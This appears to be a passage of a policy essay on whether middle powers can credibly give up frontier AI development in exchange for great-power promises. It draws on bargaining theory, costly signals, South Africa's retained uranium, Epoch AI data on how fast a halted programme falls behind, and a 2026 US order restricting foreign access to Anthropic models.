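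Fighting now is worth 4 to the declining state, which is half of 10, minus a cost of 1. Both states would prefer a permanent even split, which would be worth 5 to the declining state. But from next year fighting would be worth only 1 to the declining state, so the rising state could cut the declining state's share to a tenth, and the declining state would have to accept. Even if the rising state handed over everything in the first year, the declining state could expect only 1.9 in total, so it does better to fight now. In general, the declining state attacks when δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, c is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight on next year relative to this one.

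Neither state in this example is greedy or mistaken about the other. Fearon thinks something similar happened before 1914. Russian leaders might have liked to promise that they would not push too hard in the Balkans once their army had grown, but such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He adds that a declining state may fight because it fears having to accept a bad peace later, even if it does not fear a later attack. That fear describes many middle powers better than fear of invasion does. Japan has little reason to expect an American attack, but it has reason to wonder what terms it would get for American AI in ten years. It would not start a war over this, but it could refuse the deal and keep building, which is its equivalent of fighting now.

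*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and disputes over strategic assets share a mechanism, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. The shift may come from outside the bargain, as when one economy grows faster than another, or from the bargain itself, when a concession today makes the other side stronger tomorrow. Fearon gives the example of Finland, which refused in 1939 to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns doubted that he would stop there, and the Winter War followed.

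Renouncing frontier AI could cause both kinds of shift at once. Progress in AI may strengthen the promisor whatever the other state does, and the renouncing state also gives up some of its means of holding the promisor to its word. Renouncing in small steps might ease the problem. According to Fearon, bargaining over strategic land leads to war only under restrictive conditions, when even the smallest feasible transfer changes the military odds abruptly. If Horowitz and Kahn are right that the value of AI is continuous, a state could give up its programme in stages and watch how the promisor behaved after each one. Stages would not help if the promisor's own progress were abrupt.

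### The condition for keeping a promise

A standard result about repeated dealings shows what has to change for a promise to fail. A promisor does at least as well by keeping its word as by breaking it if

G ≤ P + δv/(1 − δ)

Here G is the one-time gain from breaking the promise, P is the penalty for breaking it, v is the yearly value of cooperation from next year on, and δ is the discount factor, the weight the promisor gives to next year relative to this one. The present value of cooperation in all later years is δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ). The promisor loses this amount if the other side stops cooperating for good after a breach.

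In an invented case, δ is 0.9 and cooperation is worth 10 a year (v), so future cooperation is worth 90. The promisor would gain only 60 (G) by breaking its promise and would face no penalty, so it keeps its word. Then its AI programme pulls far ahead. It needs the other state's researchers, equipment and markets less, so v falls to 3 and future cooperation is worth only 27. It can also extract more by coercion, so G rises to 100. Now only a penalty of at least 73 will hold it to its promise, even though neither its aims nor the text of the agreement has changed.

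What counts as G depends on the promise. If a great power has promised not to attack, G is whatever it could gain by conquest or coercion. If it has promised to defend another state, G is the losses it avoids by staying out of the war. If it has promised to supply AI, G may be only a batch of chips that its own companies want, but it is tempted again with every shipment.

The condition also assumes that the other side notices a breach and responds. Suppose the renouncing state detects only half the cases in which the promisor gives it an older model than promised. The expected loss in the original example then falls from 90 to 45, so a breach that gains 60 becomes worthwhile. A dependent state may also notice a breach and do nothing, since poor service is better than none. The promisor then loses no future cooperation, and only the penalty P can restrain it.

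### Power shifts and type shifts

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, apply this theory to advanced AI. They fear that the United States might gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all others and keep that position. An adversary might expect Washington to use such a lead to end its existence as an independent state, which they call *trampling*, and so attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would hold back. A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, also draws on Fearon and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

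Two obstacles make it hard for the United States to promise credibly. The first is the *power-shift problem*: a signal has to remain convincing even if the United States becomes far stronger than it is now. Its present conduct shows how it behaves while other states can constrain it, which may be a poor guide to how it would behave once they could not. The second is that its incentives to keep the promise can shrink. If AI brings massive economic growth, a forfeit that looks very large today might be trivial to the country that has to pay it.

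The *type-shift problem* is that a state's intentions can change. In models of signalling, each state usually has a fixed "type", which here means how much it would want to exploit a decisive advantage. But real governments change personnel, and officials change their minds. Adversaries may also suspect that American aims would become more aggressive as dominance came within reach.

*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) gives an older example of intentions that changed with the leadership. After defeating Austria and France, Bismarck took no Austrian territory and bound Germany by treaties so that its neighbours would see it as a restrained power. This policy delayed an alliance between Russia and France for decades, but his successors undermined it. A state that renounces frontier AI could likewise sign an agreement with one administration and depend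 on the next to honour it.

In Fearon's argument, states can break promises without any change in their motives. But a new government can also break a promise when the balance of power has not changed. In the invented example, a leader who gives next year a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.9 values the same future cooperation at about 23 instead of 90, and so would break the promise for a gain of 60.

### Why some signals carry more weight

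A friendly statement does little to solve either problem, because an aggressive government would make one too. Theorists therefore look for *costly signals*, actions that burden the state taking them and so either reveal its intentions or change its incentives. Patell and Guest sort these signals by when the burden falls on the promisor and whether it depends on what the promisor does later.

| Signal | When the promisor pays | Does keeping the promise reduce the cost? | Example |
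|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later | Yes, to nothing | A public pledge that voters or allies would punish it for breaking |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Mobilising troops, as far as the immediate expense goes |
| Installment costs | Later, in one payment or many | No | Maintaining a nuclear base in an ally's territory |
| Reducible costs | At once, with some recovery later | Yes | A deposit that it recovers if it keeps its word |

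They test these signals in a simple model. State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A sends a signal, and State B then decides whether to start a preventive war. If B waits, A obtains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. When A has tied its hands, an aggressive A refrains only if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from domination. This condition, G ≤ P, is the earlier formula without the value of future cooperation, because a dominant state might no longer need cooperation.

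In the basic version of the model, both types of state accept a penalty for breaking the promise, so B does not learn which type A is. The signal reassures B only because the penalty would restrain either type. The signal can reveal A's type in the special case where an aggressive A would rather fight early than incur the penalty or leave its advantage unused, for example because it fears that its rival would catch up.

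Sunk costs fail for a different reason. An aggressive state gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding a preventive war, because it expects to dominate afterwards. It will therefore spend whatever a restrained state would, wait, and then attack. The money is already spent by then, so it doesn't affect the decision to attack. Installment costs have the same weakness, since the state owes them whether or not it keeps its word.

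Tying hands, or arranging to be penalized for breaking a promise, is better in principle, but the usual penalties may be too small. Political scientists call the public backlash a leader faces for breaking a commitment an *audience cost*. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the United States seemed to benefit. Other governments normally punish a breach in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might not care.

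Patell and Guest suggest that Congress could make it harder at home to break such a promise by requiring the president to consult it before using force. The effect would depend on how the law was worded. In 2011 the executive branch argued that air strikes on Libya did not amount to "hostilities" under the existing law. One bill to reform that law covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and that lasted more than a week or that the president expected to last that long. An attack with AI-derived weapons might take less time and involve no soldiers.

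Some evidence suggests that foreigners recognise such political damage at home. *Audience Costs in the Eyes of an Adversary* reports a survey experiment with 1,404 Americans, in which people in a threatened country correctly perceived that the other side's leader would suffer politically at home for backing down. The finding does not directly apply to promises of restraint, because voters who might see backing down from a threat as weak might see breaking such a promise as strong.

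Promises backed by reducible costs do not depend on public anger to enforce them. For instance, a great power that places assets in escrow with a third party has a material reason to keep its word. Patell and Guest count this among the more promising signals, though it is unfamiliar in this use and the deposit would have to be worth more than the gain from domination. They conclude that if adversaries are confident that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and want to use it, convincing them otherwise would take significant policy effort and technical breakthroughs.

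### When the audience is a renouncing state

Patell and Guest study adversaries that could start a war, and their results change when the promise is made to a state such as Canada or Japan. In their model, the United States makes sacrifices to reassure an adversary because a preventive war would be terrible for the United States. A state that renounces frontier AI gives it a weaker motive. Such a state can refuse to sign, which matters to a promisor that wants its restraint, but it has less to threaten once it has signed and dismantled its programme.

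A renouncing state also needs the promise to last longer than an adversary does. An adversary may need American restraint only until it catches up or the strategic situation changes in some other way, but a renouncing state has promised not to catch up. Patell and Guest deal only with a promise to refrain from something, whereas a renouncing state may also need the promisor to supply or defend it.

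The renouncing state's problem is easier in another respect. A great power would gain far less from trampling a peaceful middle power than from eliminating its main rival. It is more likely to break its promise by raising prices, supplying older models, or applying pressure over trade or votes in international bodies. A penalty that would not deter a bid for world domination might well deter these breaches, so tying hands could work better here than in the case Patell and Guest study.

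Sunk costs, such as an opening gift, remain poor evidence of intentions. A promisor that plans to default gains more from the other side's signature than an honest one, because it receives the renunciation without delivering everything it promised in return. It would therefore offer any opening gift that an honest promisor would. A gift to the renouncing state is still useful to that state, even if it proves nothing about the promisor's intentions. Ukraine burned the reactor fuel it received in the 1990s, so no later Russian government could take it back.

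### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

If promises weaken when power shifts, it makes sense to negotiate before the shift. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a period in which AI does so much of the world's research that a century of technological progress takes only a few years. It argues that agreements to share power after such an explosion are feasible only if people work on them beforehand. One reason it gives for acting early is the "veil of ignorance", a phrase from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. A government that could turn out to be either the leader or a follower has reason to accept terms that protect followers, but it loses that reason once it knows it will lead.

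In an invented example, two governments each have an even chance of leading in frontier AI. Without a deal, the leader will receive 100 and the follower nothing. With a deal, the leader will receive 70 and the follower 40, and the total is higher because they avoid a wasteful race. Before anyone knows who will lead, the deal is worth 55 to each government and no deal is worth 50, so both sign. Once one of them has pulled ahead, it would get 70 by staying and 100 by leaving, so it will leave unless the penalty for doing so is at least 30.

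Early agreement therefore makes a deal easier to sign but not easier to keep. Its main use is that both governments can accept a strong penalty for breaking the deal while each still thinks it might need protection. If they leave the penalty for later, whichever government is ahead will have no reason to agree to it.

Most states that forgo frontier AI would be in a different position from the two governments in the example. Japan does not have an even chance of leading, and a great power that asks others to forgo development probably expects to be ahead. There is more uncertainty about which great power will lead. If neither the United States nor China is sure of winning, each may value friends in case it loses, and middle powers can ask for more while that uncertainty lasts.

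MacAskill and Moorhouse also propose distributing data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. This would keep v high in the formula, because the leader would still need what other countries had. They add that if decision-makers understood how large the gains from a well-managed transition could be, they might care more about managing it well and less about increasing their own share. That is possible, but it depends on leaders being content with a smaller share of a larger total.

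### What reputation can do

A great power that cheats one small state may lose the trust of many others. Cebul and colleagues base their theory of assurances partly on this point. They argue that coercion requires a believable threat to punish defiance and a believable promise not to punish compliance. Greater power strengthens the threat but weakens the promise, because a strong state can easily make another demand. It can make its promise more believable by building a record of leaving compliant states alone.

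In *The Art of Coercion*, Pauly (2025) calls a similar tension the *assurance dilemma*. Strong states succeed in coercing others only about a third of the time, and he argues that their targets often refuse because they expect to be punished even if they comply. Libya is one of his nuclear cases. Cebul and colleagues write that before dismantling his programme, Gaddafi repeatedly sought and received assurances that the United States would not press for regime change. They think Washington arguably broke those assurances in 2011. If a coalition threatened sanctions and force to make a state renounce AI, as the draft by Scher and colleagues allows, it would also have difficulty convincing that state that it would show restraint afterwards.

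To test their theory, Cebul and colleagues presented 1,028 Americans with an imaginary crisis in March 2018. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers as the Senkakus, and said it looked forward to peaceful relations. Some respondents read that China had military superiority in the region, and others that the United States did. Some read that China had kept to an earlier territorial deal with Vietnam, and others that it had pressed Vietnam for further concessions.

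Chinese superiority lowered respondents' belief in China's assurances by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, while a record of restraint raised it by about 0.35. That record also made respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist the demand, but had no detectable effect on whether they believed China's threat. It seemed to help just as much when China was the stronger side, which is encouraging because the state making the promise in an AI agreement would almost certainly be the stronger party.

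The effects are modest, however. China's record alone accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in respondents' answers about its assurances. The respondents were ordinary citizens, and governments may judge differently. The experiment cannot separate the effect of a broken agreement from that of aggression, because the version of China with a bad record had also behaved aggressively. Superiority in one region is also a much smaller shift than the one Patell and Guest have in mind. They cite another survey experiment which found that audience costs can make assurances credible. But audiences may forgive an ally for a breach they would condemn in a rival, and many of the states that would rely on an American promise are American allies.

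A good record can help in two ways, but only the second addresses the commitment problem. It may show that a government has limited aims, which removes uncertainty about its present intentions but does not stop its incentives from changing. Cebul and colleagues note that reputation can also make an agreement enforceable, if the government values it enough to give up the gain from breaking its word.

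With the invented numbers, a promisor that cheated one state after the power shift would gain 100 and lose future cooperation worth 27, for a net gain of 73. If three similar states also stopped cooperating in response, it would lose another 81 and would do better to keep its promise. But the same shift may tempt it to cheat all four states, which would gain it 400 and lose it 108. Reputation is therefore a strong restraint on a promisor that wants to exploit one partner while it still needs the others, but only a weak one once the promisor is powerful enough to gain from cheating them all.

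### Doubts about a decisive advantage

The pessimistic argument is strongest if AI gives one state a decisive strategic advantage, because the victims of a broken promise could then do nothing about it. Patell and Guest say it is "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible. To gain one, a state would have to reduce the damage it expected from retaliation below a disastrous level, and the studies they cite suggest that this would require meeting a series of demanding technical conditions. Adversaries may also doubt that the United States is on course for such a lead, or expect any lead to be temporary. If so, Patell and Guest think even partial reassurance might prevent an attack.

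This is less reassuring for a renouncing state than for a nuclear power. Japan and Canada have no nuclear weapons, so they cannot threaten nuclear retaliation as China and Russia can. A supplier could also fall behind on its deliveries or raise its prices without having a decisive advantage. In the invented example, the promise failed because the gain from breaking it rose by two-thirds and the value of cooperation fell by 70 per cent. Both changes could happen without the supplier coming close to world domination.

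Weak states have long lived beside much stronger ones. The United States could have overpowered Canada at any time in the past hundred years, but it has not invaded. Presumably trade, alliance and American domestic politics made good relations worth more to the United States than anything it could have gained by force. AI would weaken that restraint if it made Canada's cooperation much less valuable to the United States, or coercion much more profitable. A state that gave up frontier AI development but could rebuild its own programme would have some protection against both.

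## Is giving up frontier AI easier to reverse than giving up nuclear weapons?

A state that can rebuild its AI programme has a fallback if a promisor raises its prices or stops delivering. Reversibility can be *absolute*, meaning the state can regain the capability it gave up, or *relative*, meaning it can regain the position it would otherwise have held. Suppose a state stops training models in 2026, and in 2029 can again train one as good as its last. It has recovered in the absolute sense, but if the leading states kept going, it is still years behind them.

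Horowitz and Kahn think a single crude nuclear weapon is enough to transform a state's position, whereas performance counts for more with AI. If they are right, a state that gave up nuclear weapons could regain most of its standing by rebuilding its old bomb, however modern its rivals' arsenals had become. A state that gave up frontier AI could recover its old models and still have lost most of its standing.

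### South Africa's uranium

South Africa built its own nuclear weapons and then took them apart. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's data sheet *Arsenal and Missile Types* lists six finished devices and part of a seventh. Each finished device held an estimated 50–60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a modified Buccaneer bomber could have delivered it. South Africa closed the plant that enriched the uranium on 1 February 1990, and later that month President F. W. de Klerk ordered the weapons destroyed. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, technicians began work in July 1990, and by September 1991 they had removed all the uranium, melted it down and put it in storage. De Klerk told parliament about the weapons and their destruction in March 1993.

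South Africa disarmed in secret rather than as part of an announced bargain, so its experience provides little evidence about whether great powers keep promises. It is better evidence of what remains after a state disarms.

*South Africa* (2023), an archived news item from the time of the inspections, reports that the government said it had destroyed all the weapon components, including drawings and computer software. Destroying the records made rebuilding harder, but it also made the disarmament harder to verify. The Belfer Center notes that South Africa's first declaration to the IAEA, in 1991, did not mention a weapons programme, and that inspectors found "apparent discrepancies" in the uranium balances at two enrichment plants. According to South African History Online, officials gave the agency thousands of pages of documents after de Klerk's announcement to help it work out how much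 material the country had produced. The agency confirmed the dismantlement in August 1994.

South Africa kept the uranium, about 220 kilograms of it, as ingots in a former silver vault at the Pelindaba research centre, according to Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives*, which calls this enough for half a dozen bombs. At NTI's figure of 50–60 kilograms per bomb, it would make about four of the old design. Technicians had used some of the original stock to make medical isotopes. Institute for Security Studies' *Why is Pretoria so jealously guarding its fissile material?* says the remainder has no immediate purpose and gives the country a "theoretical ability" to make nuclear weapons again. In 2024 the energy minister said that South Africa still had a stockpile and had declared it to the IAEA, according to Bloomberg's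 *South Africa Still Owns Highly Enriched Uranium, Netwerk24 Says*.

A government that wanted to rearm would have to repeat the design work, with few of the original engineers still of working age. But it would already have the uranium, which is the hardest material to obtain. That uranium is as useful for a bomb today as it was in 1990, whereas no part of an AI programme keeps its value for that long.

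### What each technology leaves behind

| Component | What renunciation destroys | What decays | What survives | Who controls the replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Nothing, unless the state ships it away or dilutes it | Almost nothing over decades | The full stock, if the state keeps it | The state, if it can enrich uranium; otherwise foreign suppliers |
| Warheads | The devices, and sometimes the drawings | Parts with a short shelf life | The design, if records or designers remain | The state, if the plants are on its soil |
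| Delivery systems | Missiles, where the deal covers them | Rockets and aircraft, with age | Aircraft with other military uses | The state or its arms suppliers |
| Nuclear expertise | Working teams | Practical skill, as people retire | Published physics; civilian engineers | The state's own universities and industry |
| AI chips | Nothing, unless the state surrenders them | Competitive value, within a few years | The ability to run and train older kinds of model | A few foreign companies and their governments |
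| Data centres | The largest sites, if the deal closes them | Equipment designed for older chips | Land, buildings and grid connections | The state, apart from the chips |
| Power | Nothing | Little | Power stations and grid | The state |
| AI staff | Frontier teams | Practical skill, probably fast | People in related work | The state, in competition with foreign employers |
| Algorithms | Lines of research, if the deal bans them | Value, as leaders find better methods | Published methods | Leading developers, for whatever they keep secret |
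| Model weights | Nothing, unless the state deletes every copy | Rank against newer models | The files, indefinitely | The state, by retraining; otherwise foreign developers |

Chips account for most of the cost of a data centre and lose their value fastest. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, by the non-profit research institute Epoch AI, puts the typical capital cost of a gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. A state that closed such a site for several years would keep the buildings and the grid connection. To compete at the frontier again, it would have to replace the computing hardware, which made up about two-thirds of the original cost.

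Power stations last much longer, and middle powers own theirs. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that the largest data centre known to Epoch, planned at 3.3 gigawatts, would use about 2.5 per cent of Japan's electricity, 5 per cent of France's or 9 per cent of Britain's. Each country could supply one such site, though with some strain. American AI data centres may need as much as 30 gigawatts in total by late 2027, which is about a quarter of Japan's generation, half of France's and 90 per cent of Britain's. A state would therefore have enough electricity to restart development, but probably not enough to catch up with the United States in total capacity.

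Model weights are the closest thing in AI to South Africa's ingots, because a state can store them cheaply for as long as it likes. But newer models soon overtake them. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's GPT-5 led with 150 in August 2025, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 162 ten months later. A stored copy of the world's best model would therefore have fallen behind the frontier within a year.

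Staff may be harder to keep than files or buildings. A nuclear engineer who leaves weapons work can move to civilian reactors in the same country, while an AI researcher whose government has given up frontier development can get a job at a foreign company that still does it. Those who stay would lose practice, especially if the agreement also banned areas of research, as the draft by Scher and colleagues would. No state has yet given up frontier AI in this way, so how quickly a national team would disperse is a guess.

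South Africa and Ukraine differed most in who controlled the materials and plants needed for a nuclear arsenal. South Africa had enriched its own uranium and kept it in its own vault, whereas Ukraine would have depended largely on Russian plants to maintain its warheads. A middle power that relies on imported chips is closer to Ukraine's position.

### Reasons to expect a quick restart

If a state decided to rebuild, construction would take a few years at most. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's Stargate Abilene site in Texas at around two years and $32 billion. xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days, after being told to expect two years. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) uses Epoch's data to give a range of just over a year to about 3.6 years from the start of construction to operation. Epoch's build-time data cover only American sites, whose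 owners had chips on order, so a government starting again after a gap might well take longer.

A nuclear state that had given up its uranium would need longer to reverse that decision than a state that had given up frontier AI. South Africa's enrichment plant had run for about 3,000 "cascade-days" by the time it closed. If the plant worked as a single cascade, or chain of enrichment stages, that is more than eight years of operation.

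A returning state might not need to train a model at all. Developers of *open-weight models* publish the weights, so anyone with enough compute can run them. Epoch AI found that between January and May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they were six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities. Epoch warns that its four-month estimate may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies do not always release their best models. Even if the true lag is a year, a state that had stopped work could download a model far better than its last one.

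Developers who start later also pay less to reach the same level. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, written for RAND, an American research organisation, Sytsma (2026) sets out a framework in which each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. After someone demonstrates a frontier capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then find it worth acquiring, so keeping it from them takes increasing enforcement, even if the policy never changes. Sytsma concludes that export controls and similar measures can delay the spread of a capability but may not prevent it permanently.

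Sytsma writes about keeping dangerous capabilities away from untrustworthy actors, but the same fall in costs would help a state that had given up frontier AI in return for a promise that was then broken. The longer that state waited, the less it would cost to reproduce what it had given up. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* also says that the dollar cost of reaching a given level of capability falls rapidly, and Epoch's earlier work found that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year.

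All this supports absolute reversibility quite strongly. But Sytsma's framework concerns capabilities that somebody has already demonstrated, and it does not imply that reaching the current frontier becomes cheaper. It is also a stylised model, so a government cannot use it to estimate how many years it would have to wait.

An article in Lawfare argues that three years of American restrictions on chips and chip-making equipment failed to open a durable gap with China, and that Chinese models are now at or near the frontier. If export controls could not hold China back, a promisor might not be able to hold back a state that gave up frontier AI and then changed its mind. Epoch AI's figures, however, show that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. China also has a large AI industry and never stopped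 developing models, so its record is a weak guide to how a middle power would do after a halt.

### Reasons to expect a slow one

The strongest argument against easy reversal is that the promisor, or one of its allies, may control the supply of chips. A renouncing state would most want to restart development after the promisor had cut off its access to AI, and the promisor could then refuse export licences for chips too. Even if the state had stored model weights, kept its engineers and prepared a data centre building, it could be left without modern chips.

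Another supplier would not soon fill the gap. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, increased production a hundredfold by 2027, it would not reach half of Nvidia's output. The article defends American export controls, but Epoch AI's analysis also finds a large gap. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from nearly 3 times to 9. Multiplying the two 2028 figures suggests that Nvidia would still supply roughly a hundred times as much computing power as Huawei that year. A small state needs only a tiny fraction of Huawei's output, but it would be competing for it with Chinese companies that are also short of chips.

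The short lag of open models might not last either, because it depends on other people's decisions. Most of the strongest open-weight models in Epoch's data come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing for commercial reasons or on government orders. An article in Just Security argues that Chinese laboratories have systematically extracted capabilities from American models through *distillation*, training a "student" model to replicate the behaviour of a "teacher". If much of their progress comes from this, American companies could lengthen the lag by protecting their models better. An agreement to restrain AI could also end the supply of open models, since states worried about dangerous capabilities would have good reason to stop anyone from publishing models that have them.

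Progress at the frontier could also speed up. If AI systems take over much of the work of AI research, each generation may help its owner build the next one faster, and a state without such systems would fall behind at an increasing rate, as in the intelligence explosion that MacAskill and Moorhouse consider. Epoch finds that progress has already sped up once. The best models gained 6 points a year before the introduction of *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering, and have gained 14 a year since September 2024. The new kind of model explains that change better than automated research does, so the change doesn't prove that a lead would run away, but it does show that a state cannot assume today's pace will hold when it decides how long it can stop without falling too far behind.

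Physical limits may slow the leaders. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that developers now have to build large new data centres and expand chip production, which takes much longer than renting a few computers. Slower growth in compute would help a state returning to frontier AI, though it would face the same waiting lists, behind those already on them.

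### A two-year halt in numbers

Epoch's figures allow a rough estimate of how far a halt would set a state back. Its trend line puts the best models at about 167 on the index in October 2026. Suppose a renouncing state starts at 159, level with the best open-weight models, and stops development for two years. It keeps its old weights without improving them, and keeps enough chips to run any model it can get. Assume that wherever development continues, the leaders gain 14 points a year and open models stay 8 points behind.

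| Who stops, and what the state can use | Best models in October 2028 | Best model the renouncing state can run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone stops | 167 | 159 | 8 |
| Only the renouncing state stops, and it can use open models | 195 | 187 | 8 |
| Only the renouncing state stops, and it cannot use open models | 195 | 159 | 36 |

If everyone stops, the state loses no ground in model quality, but it could still lose ground in hardware if the halt covers training but not data center construction. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months. Two more years at that rate would multiply it by about eleven, and the leaders would be able to advance much faster after the halt than before it.

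If the renouncing state is the only one to stop and it can still use open models, it ends up with far better AI than it gave up. For many middle powers, these models would be better than their own. The highest-scoring model from the French company Mistral in Epoch's table, released in April 2026, scored 142.5, when the open-weight Kimi K2.6 from the Chinese company Moonshot had already reached 151. However, the state loses the ability to make such models. If developers stopped publishing open models in October 2028 and rebuilding took two years, the state's gap with the frontier would grow from 8 points to 36 before its new programme had trained anything.

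The state that stops alone and without open models has a gap of 36 points, worth about two and a half years of progress. It can recover its old capability at once, by running its old weights, but recovering its old position takes much longer. Let g be the leaders' yearly gain, r the state's yearly gain after it restarts, h the length of the halt and b the time it takes to rebuild, with h and b in years. The halt and the rebuilding add g(h + b) points to the original gap, and the state then closes it by r − g points a year. Returning to the original gap therefore takes

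T = g(h + b)/(r − g)

years of training. If the state can restart immediately and gain 28 points a year, twice the leaders' pace, it needs two years. If it first spends two years building data centres, it needs four years after that, so it returns to its old position six years after the halt ends. If it can only match the leaders' pace, it never does.

One developer in Epoch's table, xAI, improved at twice the leaders' pace. Its score rose from 130.8 in December 2024 to 146.9 in July 2025, or about 28 points a year. But xAI had one of the largest clusters in the world, and part of the gain came from its one-time switch to reasoning models. Over the next thirteen months it gained only 9 points. A renouncing state would have to keep up xAI's earlier pace for years rather than seven months.

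The results depend heavily on the assumptions. If automated research doubled the leaders' pace in the second year, they would reach 209, the gap would be 50 points, and a state that gained 28 points a year after restarting would never close it. Epoch's projection stops at the beginning of 2027, and its 90 per cent interval for the next leading model at that date runs from 166 to 176, which is wider than the gap between open and closed models. The measures of that gap also differ somewhat. At 14 points a year, 8 points should take about seven months rather than four. The four-month figure treats an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher, the lag was six months. Equal numbers of points also don't have equal strategic value, since the last few might matter little or might include the ability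 to automate research.

### Keeping the means to restart

A government negotiating a renunciation can influence several of these quantities. It might agree to close its largest sites, surrender its chips and let its researchers leave. Or it might agree only to pause, in which case it would stop training frontier models but keep using its chips for ordinary services and paying its researchers to evaluate foreign models and build small ones. A pause keeps b close to zero and r high.

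A state that could quickly resume frontier AI development would also give the great power a reason to keep its promises. Ukraine could no longer do this after the last warheads had left. The state would not need to actually resume development, as long as the great power believed that it could.

The same capacity makes the deal less secure for the promisor. A state that keeps its staff and chips could accept the benefits of the deal for years and then resume work when it suited. The calculation behind the 16-chip limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues implies that 1,600 H100 chips, worth about $50 million at 2025 prices, could exceed the draft's absolute ceiling on training in about a week if they worked together with no loss of efficiency. Many middle powers would want at least that many chips just to run AI services.

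How much inspection the promisor needs depends on how long the other state would take to restart. Suppose the promisor needs six months to organise sanctions. If the other state would need two years to rebuild, yearly inspections leave ample time to respond. Satellites would help, because Epoch notes that the cooling equipment of large data centres is visible from space. If the state could resume within two months, even monthly inspections would come too late for sanctions to stop it. The promisor would then want inspectors or monitoring equipment at the site all the time, because a data centre that switches from running models to training them may look the same from above. Epoch also notes that outsiders often do not know who is using the compute inside a finished building.

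Other states may worry about what a renouncing state keeps even if they trust its government. President Obama wrote to President Jacob Zuma in 2011 and 2013, asking South Africa to give up or dilute its uranium. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute, he offered low-enriched uranium worth $5 million if South Africa sent the material to the United States, and Zuma refused. CSIS links the requests to concern about security at the Pelindaba nuclear site, which two armed teams broke into in 2007, and does not suggest that Washington expected South Africa to rearm. Stored model weights would raise a similar concern, but a thief could copy them and leave the originals in place.

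How a state receives AI also affects how easily it could restart development. Every shipment of chips adds to its capacity to train models as well as run them, so the more chips a promisor delivers, the more it has to inspect. If the promisor provides only an online service and keeps the models and chips in its own territory, it has little reason to fear a restart, but the renouncing state has nothing to restart with if the service ends.

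The two sides could try to agree on a restart time between these extremes, for example by capping the number of chips the state may keep. Twelve months might give inspectors enough time to notice a restart and the promisor enough time to respond. But at the current pace, the renouncing state would fall another 14 points behind in that time, nearly twice the gap it started with in the example.

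## How reliable has access to foreign technology been?

How often suppliers cut off their customers partly determines how much a state that gives up frontier AI development should spend on keeping the ability to restart it. No state has yet given up frontier AI in return for access, so the evidence comes from ordinary buyers. In the most direct case, in June 2026, the United States barred all foreigners, including citizens of allied countries, from two of the world's most capable AI models three days after their release.

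### The order of 12 June

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5 uses the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 from the start only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. They belonged to Project Glasswing, which gives chosen organisations Anthropic's strongest models for finding security flaws. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* reports that the group included roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries.

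On 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its older models available. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

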